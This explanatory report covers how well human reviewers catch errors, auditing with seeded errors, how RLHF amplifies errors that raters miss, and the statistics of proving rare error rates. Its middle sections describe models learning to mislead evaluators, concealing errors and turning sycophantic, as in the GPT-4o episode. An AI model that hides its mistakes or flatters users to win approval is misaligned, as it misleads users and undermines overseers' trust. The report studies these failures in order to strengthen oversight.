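Journals have tested their reviewers for decades, and the tests are cleaner when the journals plant the errors themselves. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to each of 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

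Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* that reviewers who had just attended a workshop or worked through a training package found about three major errors on average, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking for errors or listing them. In the Times Higher Education letter *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015), a participant in another *BMJ* experiment of this kind said the paper was so bad that they listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. But in the 2008 study, the reviewers who did not reject the papers found even fewer errors, though they had good reason to mention a serious flaw.

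Adding a different kind of specialist has worked better. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned manuscripts at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* to the usual two clinical reviewers or to those two plus a statistician. Evaluators who didn't know which papers had gone to a statistician scored 115 manuscripts before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180. Papers reviewed without a statistician improved by about 4.6 points, and adding one increased the improvement by a further 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7).

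The papers sent to a statistician had three reviewers instead of two, so some of the gain could have come from the extra reader. The largest improvements were in quantitative methods, clear reporting and study design, which suggests the statistician's knowledge helped. The trial measured the quality of the revised paper and did not count errors caught.

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues found only one other randomised trial of adding a statistician to peer review in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016). Together, the two trials showed a moderate benefit, but both took place at *Medicina Clínica*, and the other trial analysed only 43 of its 82 manuscripts.

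### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have studied it mostly in visual search, where volunteers look for a letter in a display or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from about 10% to 30% or 40%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

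*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could distinguish targets from other items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they required much stronger evidence before reporting a rare one.

A reviewer who gets used to finding nothing can miss more errors even if their knowledge hasn't changed. Suppose their suspicion of each item is a normally distributed score that averages 0 for correct items and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If they flag every item that scores above 1, they catch 84% of errors and wrongly flag 16% of correct items. If they raise the threshold to 2, they catch only 50% of errors and wrongly flag about 2% of correct items.

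Caruso and colleagues found no sign that professionals were less affected than novices. The effect was larger when people were told after each item whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. Small studies reported the largest effects, which could mean that disappointing results went unpublished.

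Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from totals alone, because a reviewer whose mind wanders and who answers "nothing there" makes fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, just as a stricter reviewer does. Shorter sessions should help with mind wandering but would do less for a reviewer who has come to expect no errors.

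Reading a medical answer is not much like scanning a suitcase, so applying these results to text is an extrapolation. Still, different expectations may explain part of the gap between first-pass reviewers and adjudicators in Cecil and Freedman's study. They told first-pass reviewers in the guidelines to expect many or most sections to be accurate, whereas the adjudicators knew that someone had reported an error in the excerpts they were judging.

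### Measuring sensitivity with seeded errors

An auditor can't calculate a reviewer's sensitivity (the share of errors the reviewer finds) from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. The auditor can estimate it by seeding the work with known errors without telling the reviewer where they are. If the reviewer finds 12 of 20, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer finds 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%.

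Seeded errors that are easier to find than real ones overstate a specialist's sensitivity, as they do a generalist's. Suppose a specialist catches 90% of blatant errors and 30% of subtle ones, and four in five real errors are subtle. The specialist's true sensitivity is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, but a test in which half the seeded errors are blatant would estimate it at 60%.

Seeded errors tend to be too easy because people usually start with mistakes they would notice themselves. In the *BMJ* papers, reviewers found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other planted error. More than 60% of those who rejected the papers mentioned it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. They scored roughly 30% across all nine planted errors, but would have scored much higher on a test made up only of randomisation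 errors.

Mistakes that specialists have found in earlier outputs make better seeds than invented ones, although they still leave out the kinds that nobody has caught. Someone also has to confirm that each seed is wrong. In 35 of Cecil and Freedman's sections, neither the reviewers nor the AI judge found the error that GPT-4.1 was supposed to plant, possibly because the model hadn't planted one.

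Seeding too many errors can also distort the measurement. If 2% of real outputs contain errors and the auditor seeds errors in another 20%, the reviewer may come to expect errors and flag outputs more readily than usual. A low seeding rate avoids this but takes longer to yield a usable estimate.

### What raises a specialist's sensitivity

The most direct evidence for requiring reviewers to check sources comes from clinical trials that changed their main outcome after registration. A reviewer can detect such a switch by comparing the paper with the trial's public registry entry. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) gave 119 manuscripts to junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial, along with a short training module and an online form that required this comparison. The junior researchers caught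 61% of the switches, compared with 11% for the journals' usual reviewers.

The same form broke eight reporting requirements into specific yes-or-no questions. The novices detected 86% of incompletely reported items, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers. Nobody had asked the usual reviewers to comment on every item, so the comparison overstates the form's benefit. The novices also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 61% compared with 77%, so someone has to check the items they flag.

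Only recommending a checklist achieves much less. Cobo and colleagues also enclosed a reporting guideline with some manuscripts and found no significant improvement. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded that emails reminding reviewers to check such lists probably have little or no effect. Chauvin and colleagues' form may have worked better because it required an answer to every question.

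The most detailed list of errors in AI output comes from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, who compiled it with scientists checking answers about their own papers. It has 20 error patterns in seven groups: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures. When reading without the list, all ten scientists in the second stage noticed misinterpretations of their work, and eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point. One saw that an answer explained diffractive optics by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction. The scientists were much worse at noticing invented citations until the list prompted them to look.

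This suggests giving experts a short checklist of what they tend to overlook, such as references and page numbers, and letting them read freely for everything else. But the scientists used the checklist on a second reading of the same answers, and no comparison group reread the answers without it, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading.

Independent second readings help when one flag is enough to send an item to adjudication. If three reviewers each catch 21% of errors independently, 51% of errors get at least one flag, but only 11% get flags from a majority. The gain is smaller when reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

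The readings should be separate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. One of them, having two people search together, did not improve detection. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and they also increased false alarms.

The second reader can be an AI model, as long as a person still reads the output independently. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the general practitioners confirmed about 170 errors that the AI judge had missed, and at least one first-pass reviewer had flagged most of them.

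## What training on ratings that miss errors does to a model

Wrong judgements enter a model's training data both when raters click the wrong button and when they can't see an error. Careless clicks go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out once a developer has collected enough of them. A blind spot that raters share skews their ratings in the same direction, so collecting more ratings doesn't correct for it, just as a majority vote doesn't.

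Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that when raters' judgments shift in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift, even if the raters never influence each other. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) They write about raters under stress and offer a hypothesis without field data, but the same reasoning applies to raters who share a gap in their knowledge.

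### From a slight preference to a high error rate

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts choices between two answers into scores. If raters choose the wrong answer over the correct one in a share w of comparisons, the difference in reward is

**reward gap = ln(w / (1 − w))**

When raters can't see the error and both answers are equally well written, w is 50% and the gap is zero. If the wrong answer is slightly more fluent or assertive, w might be 55%, which gives a gap of 0.20 in its favour.

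The developer then trains the main model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which a number β sets how strongly training favours high reward. In the simplest case, where all wrong answers to a question earn one reward and all correct answers earn another, training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the reward for a wrong answer minus the reward for a correct one. The table applies this formula to a model that starts with a 10% error rate, with β set to 5 for illustration.

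| How often raters choose the wrong answer | Reward gap | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (they usually see the error) | −1.39 | 0.01% |
| 50% (they can't see it) | 0 | 10% |
| 55% (they can't see it, and it reads slightly better) | 0.20 | 23% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 46% |

Idealized training nearly eliminates the errors that raters can see. Errors they can't see stay as common as before, so they make up most of what remains. If answers containing these errors have slightly better style, the errors become more than twice as common. Real training only approximates this ideal, and it has little to amplify if the starting model almost never makes the error.

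Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answers more sycophantic on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the rest.

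Raters can also reward concealment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a formal model in which a person compares two attempts at a task, both containing an error, and prefers the one that hides its error. If raters penalise only visible errors, an AI model can improve its score either by making fewer errors or by making them harder to see.

### What happened to human evaluators

The best-known measurement of this effect is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with about seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

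For each task, people evaluated outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The 35 evaluators for question answering were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per answer. The ten evaluators for programming were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

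The rewards imitated human judgement. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the students tended to write only two or three simple tests.

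| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. By these figures, the evaluators' sensitivity fell from 59% to 35% in the first case and from 70% to 52% in programming. They spent at least as long on the outputs from after RLHF, so reduced effort doesn't explain the drop. Those outputs contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer self-contradictory arguments. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

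In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received none of the passages. On the programming task, the training code also truncated roughly a third of the prompts.

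Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward, using full passages instead of cut ones, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward increase at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original effect did not return, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation. The team didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

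The critique makes Wen and colleagues' figures a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The critique matters less for errors that only specialists can detect, because a reward model without the passage is much like a rater without the subject knowledge. But the model being trained usually lacked the necessary text too, so the experiment can't show whether a model that knew the correct answer would have given it up for a more persuasive wrong one.

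Other recent work supports the distinction between noise and bias. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports that a system trained to combine several judges' scores still performed fairly well when 30% of its training ratings were randomly noisy, but did much worse when 50% were systematically distorted. The comparison is only rough because the percentages differ.

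*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes training a model on unreliable examples and then on unreliable comparisons between answers. Direct preference optimization, a common method of learning from comparisons, failed under these conditions. Using the comparisons to replace bad training examples worked better, including when the feedback came from people working under time limits. This suggests that a specialist who finds an error should correct the example as well as giving it a low rating.

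### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Popular approval of the update conflicted with closer reading of its responses. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

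OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI released the model, some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users given the model in a trial seemed to like it. No evaluation used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered the testers' concerns but released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking releases because of qualitative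 warnings, even when user trials look good.

Users could see the flattery and may have liked it, so these were not errors that only specialists could detect. The expert testers were experienced model designers, not authorities on a subject. But the few people who read closely had noticed something that did not show up in the aggregate ratings, and the company had no rule for how much weight to give their warning. Chandna and colleagues add that this kind of episode comes from optimising for users' feedback, which differs in important ways from optimising for paid raters' judgements.

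### How much auditing would make correct answers pay

A developer could counter the bias by having specialists audit some of the training items and penalise the errors they find. Suppose a wrong answer earns g more than a correct one when nobody detects the error. Specialists audit a share q of items at random, catch errors with sensitivity s and subtract a penalty L for each. A wrong answer is then audited and caught with probability q·s, so its expected advantage is g − q·s·L. The correct answer earns more when

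**q·s·L > g**

With g = 0.2 (the gap when raters choose the wrong answer 55% of the time), s = 0.6 and L = 5, the audit rate must exceed 0.2 ÷ (0.6 × 5), or about 6.7%. If the sensitivity s is instead 0.21, the average for first-pass reviewers in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, the audit rate must exceed 19%.

This condition concerns averages, and the penalties that make the average negative are rare. At an audit rate of 10%, specialists catch only 6% of wrong answers. Those answers lose 4.8 each and the rest gain 0.2, so the average wrong answer loses 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Roughly 560 wrong answers are needed before the average loss is two standard errors from zero. If one training answer in a hundred contains such an error, reaching that number takes about 56,000 answers and 5,600 audits.

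Specialists also penalise some correct answers. If they wrongly flag a share f of them, the condition becomes

**q·(s − f)·L > g**

At a specificity of 90%, f is 0.1 and the required audit rate rises to 8%. If f is as large as s, no amount of auditing is enough. Mistaken penalties can also outnumber deserved ones. In 1,000 audits with a 1% error rate, these specialists would catch six errors and penalise 99 correct answers. Training would then discourage whatever triggers false alarms, such as correct but unusual claims. Adjudicating each flag before penalising an answer would reduce this problem.

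An average audit rate can also hide strata that nobody audits. Suppose specialists audit 20% of items in one half of the subjects and none in the other half, for an overall rate of 10%, which satisfies the original condition. A model can tell the subjects apart, and wrong answers still gain 0.2 in the unaudited half. Under the idealised formula with β = 5, an initial error rate of 10% falls to 1.5% in the audited half and rises to 23% in the other, so the overall rate rises to about 12%. A larger penalty can't fix this. The condition has to hold within each stratum, and the audit budget has to be divided so that it does.

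Sensitivity can also change during training. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.35, roughly as it did for Wen and colleagues' evaluators in the first case, the required audit rate rises from 6.7% to 11.4%. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect training on human approval to concentrate a model's errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Auditors would therefore need to remeasure sensitivity as the model changes.

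The condition also assumes that the model can produce the correct answer. If it can't, it may learn from penalties to hedge or decline, which may be an improvement but still isn't a correct answer.

An automatic detector could check every item, making q equal to 1. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy worse, and in the simplest case it equals g. They warn that practical detectors are noisy and that training may exploit the detectors' mistakes. A detector for errors that only specialists can detect would also need the knowledge that the raters lack.

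### Whether good supervision carries over

A more optimistic view is that if raters reward accuracy on the many subjects they can judge, the model may learn a general rule such as "give the correct answer" and apply it to subjects they can't judge. It would have knowledge to draw on, since a large model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rotor noise or probate law before anyone rates its answers. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, explain that a model might learn this rule because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and telling the truth may be a simpler pattern than reproducing every rater's mistakes.

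Experiments have shown that a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can avoid some of the supervisor's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy to label pictures, then trained a classifier on top of a stronger model with those labels. The new classifier reached 64.2%. With correct labels, the stronger model reached 74.9%, so training on the flawed labels closed about 42% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation, in which correction happens when the stronger model can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

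Models learn predictable mistakes more easily than random ones. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. The stronger model became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when it could easily reproduce the errors. In an extreme test on language tasks, they added the weak supervisor's label to every prompt. The strong model then closed only 0.2% of the performance gap between its supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, down from about 20%.

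Raters probably miss specialist-only errors in a relatively predictable way, because a model can easily learn that generalists approve fluent answers on unfamiliar subjects. There is still some hope when raters favor right and wrong answers equally often. Their ratings then push the model in neither direction, so what it has learned from better-supervised subjects could determine whether it answers correctly.

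Harris and colleagues told the model during training how reliable its evaluator was. In a test that rewarded agreement with users' sums, this reduced the share of wrong sums the model accepted from 47.9% to 21.6%. But the method was unstable and failed in three of nine runs.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on easy questions prepares a model for hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues sorted questions into ten levels of difficulty, based on the results of thousands of models. Training on one level helped less at more distant levels, and sometimes made performance worse than no training. But the questions that were hard for models were often not the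 ones that people find hard, so this doesn't settle what happens when people can check some subjects and not others.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use labels only from easy tasks, or none at all. On prompts about whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In maths problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a character agreeing with a randomly chosen solution. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might do better. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed when nobody has correct labels for the real task.

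Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that developers can't directly measure whether good behaviour has carried over to AI research that no human can reliably judge. Specialist-only errors are easier to deal with because some people can recognise them. A developer could train a model using ratings only from well-supervised subjects, then ask specialists to check random samples of its answers from before and after training on a subject left out of the training. Comparing the two error rates would show whether accuracy had carried over. Generalists' approval wouldn't show this, because it could rise either way.

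## What a sample can prove about rare errors

When errors are rare, specialists who read a random sample of a model's answers may well find none. A model that is wrong once in 200 answers has about a 22% chance of producing a sample of 300 with no errors, so a clean sample of that size doesn't show that a model is never wrong.

### The zero-event bound

If a share p of outputs contain an error and the reviewer never misses one, the chance of finding nothing in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would come up only 5% of the time:

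**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

If a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The limit is 1% after 300 checks with no errors, and 0.1% after 3,000.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. About 25 operations without an injury would give a limit of 12%.

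Using the upper limit as an estimate of the error rate can distort later decisions. If specialists have read 100 clean answers on tax law and 3,000 on chemistry, the limits are 3% and 0.1%. An auditor who ranked subjects by these limits would put tax law first only because specialists had read fewer answers on it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar objection to cautious upper limits and recommends combining the data with what is already known. For instance, an auditor might treat experience with similar models as equivalent to 1,000 clean checks. After 3,000 new clean checks, the limit would be about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. But if the earlier experience came from generalists, it provides no evidence about errors that only specialists can detect.

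### When the reviewer misses errors

A reviewer with sensitivity s catches an error in a given output with probability p·s, so a clean sample now has probability (1 − p·s)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

**p ≈ 3/(n·s)**

If a reviewer finds no errors in 3,000 answers, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1% for a perfect reviewer and 0.5% for one with a sensitivity of 0.2, about the average for first-pass reviewers in Cecil and Freedman's medical study. A reviewer with a sensitivity of zero will find no errors whatever the error rate, so even a very large sample can't set a limit.

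The table shows how many answers a reviewer must read without finding an error to set a given upper limit on the error rate. The sensitivity of 0.02 is the hypothetical figure used earlier for a generalist checking for specialist-only errors.

| Error rate to rule out | s = 1 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
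| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 15 million |

Physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study took about four minutes to assess a whole answer. At that speed, 15,000 answers take 1,000 hours.

A value of s estimated from seeded errors is misleading here too if the seeds are a different mix from the model's own errors. Suppose half of the seeds are specialist-only errors, and a generalist finds all of the ordinary ones and none of the others, so s is 0.5. In that case, 3,000 clean answers limit ordinary errors to 0.1% and put no limit on specialist-only errors, but the calculation using s gives a limit of 0.2% for all errors combined.

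### False alarms

The bound also requires that no flags remain, but real reviewers flag some correct answers. The simplest remedy is to adjudicate every flag. Vets do something similar when they want to show that a region's cattle are free of an infection. They choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and calculate the chance that their tests would find nothing if the infection were that common (reviewed by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). They usually treat specificity as perfect, because staff investigate every positive result until they confirm it or show it to be false. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a paper on polio in Nigeria, makes the same assumption for the same reason.

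Having a specialist check each flagged answer takes fairly little work in an audit of AI answers. A reviewer with 99% specificity raises about 30 false alarms in 3,000 correct answers, so the specialist has about 30 flags to check instead of 3,000 answers to read. If the specialist wrongly dismisses some real errors, the sensitivity of the whole process falls, and the auditor should use that lower figure to calculate the bound on the error rate.

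Without adjudication, an auditor can try to subtract the false alarms statistically. Solving the earlier formula for the reported rate to find p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

**p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (s + specificity − 1)**

The generalist in the first example of this report had a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%, and reported an error rate of 1.58%. The correction gives 0.0058/0.29, or 2%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for scores from AI judges.

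Correcting the reported error rate for the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity works poorly for rare errors because the auditor never knows the specificity exactly. Suppose 0.1% of 10,000 answers contain an error, and a reviewer has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%. On average, the reviewer flags six wrong answers and about 100 correct ones, so the reported rate is about 1.06%. The corrected estimate then depends heavily on the specificity the auditor assumes.

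| Specificity the auditor assumes | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.07% |
| 99.0% (the true value) | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.27% |

Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 40,000 answers already known to be correct. Even if the specificity were known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the error rate itself.

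Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data were compatible with anything from no infections to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance in the corrected figure came from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

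Studies of AI judges have the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on a set of film recommendations from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to decide whether two reviewers had made similar comments. The model's specificity was 96.8% (91 of 94 decisions correct), so whenever it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the corrected rate was negative and the study set it to zero. With only 94 labels, the real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

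The correction fails when a reviewer flags wrong answers no more often than correct ones. A generalist who flags 2% of answers containing specialist-only errors and 2% of correct answers will flag 2% overall whatever the true error rate, and the correction's denominator will be zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), confidence intervals can widen sharply well before the denominator reaches zero.

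When a judge flags nothing, the correction fails in a different way, by giving an error rate of zero or less. The zero-event bound allows for missed defects, but it depends on using the right sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations between customers and an AI agent, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The judge's measured sensitivity was about 0.2. If it had caught each defect independently with that probability, the chance of missing all 23 would have been only 0.6%. This comparison is rough because the study measured sensitivity by type of defect, not for each turn of a conversation. Still, the judge was probably less sensitive on this batch than average, or it repeatedly missed the same kind of defect.

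### Similar answers count for less

The bound treats each answer as a separate piece of evidence. But if a model gets the dose of a medicine right in one answer, it will probably get it right in nine answers to rewordings of the same question. Survey statisticians allow for this with an *effective sample size*:

**effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

Here m is the number of answers in each group of similar answers. The correlation ρ is 0 if answers in a group are no more alike than answers from different groups, and 1 if the answers in a group are always all right or all wrong.

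If ρ is 0.1, a sample of 3,000 answers in 300 groups of ten has a divisor of 1.9 and an effective size of about 1,580. If the reviewer finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.19% for a perfect reviewer and 0.95% for one with a sensitivity of 0.2. If ρ is 1, the effective size falls to 300 and the limit for a perfect reviewer rises to 1%.

The formula is an approximation, and it can be too cautious for samples without errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own error rate. For the same 300 groups with ρ at 0.1, that model puts the limit at about 0.14% for a reviewer who catches every error. Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a sample without errors. The auditor can use a value from an earlier audit that found errors, or count groups instead of answers,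 which is the same as setting ρ to 1.

The error rate also depends on what counts as one trial. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But users receive individual responses, and the published numbers are not enough to calculate the share of responses that were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were affected.

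Sampling the same prompt many times may reveal little about other prompts, because a model can respond very differently to even a close rewording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how likely several small models were to answer harmful questions. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million probability of answering one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% probability under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. Someone could have sampled the original question 10,000 times without getting a harmful answer and still have learned almost nothing about that rewording.

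### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper limit doesn't tell a developer whether a new model is better than an old one. Kaur looks at how far a clean result should move belief between two particular error rates. (Kaur writes about harmful outputs, but the mathematics is the same for errors.) The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower rate:

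**likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n**

A ratio of 1 means that a clean result favours neither error rate. The smaller the ratio, the more strongly a clean result favours the lower rate.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model with an error rate of 0.1% gets through 520 prompts without an error 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.05% does so 77% of the time. An error-free sample is therefore 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should lower the chance of the higher one from 50% to 44%. Finding no errors is unsurprising for either model, because they would average only about half an error and a quarter of an error per sample.

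The same 520 prompts are quite informative about more common errors. A model with an error rate of 1% would answer all of them without an error only 0.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would do so about 7% of the time. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, a clean result cuts the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds tenfold from an error rate toward half that rate takes 458 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

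The shift the developer needs depends on how much worse it is to release a bad model than to delay unnecessarily. If it is 100 times worse and the odds start even, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold shift, which takes about 9,200 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%.

Finding one error can be evidence for a lower or a higher error rate, depending on which rates are compared. Among 520 answers, a model with a 1% error rate would produce about five errors on average, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce between two and three. Finding exactly one error is therefore about seven times as likely at the lower rate. If the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, that result is more likely at the higher rate, but only by a factor of 1.5.

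### Why sensitivity matters more than extra prompts

Kaur also shows that for any fixed number of prompts, a clean result can't provide the required evidence if the error rate is below a certain threshold. With 100,000 prompts, if a clean result must double the odds that the error rate has halved, the threshold is about 1.4 errors per 100,000 answers. Kaur argues that once the budget is used up, only a more sensitive scoring method can provide that evidence for a rarer kind of failure.

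If the true error rate is p and a reviewer catches a fraction s of errors, the reviewer will find errors at a rate of p·s. The strength of a clean result from a sample of n outputs therefore depends on n·s. The table shows the probability, after a clean result, that the error rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%, if the two rates were considered equally likely beforehand.

| Clean answers | s = 1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0 |
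|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 38% | 50% |
| 50,000 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 50% |

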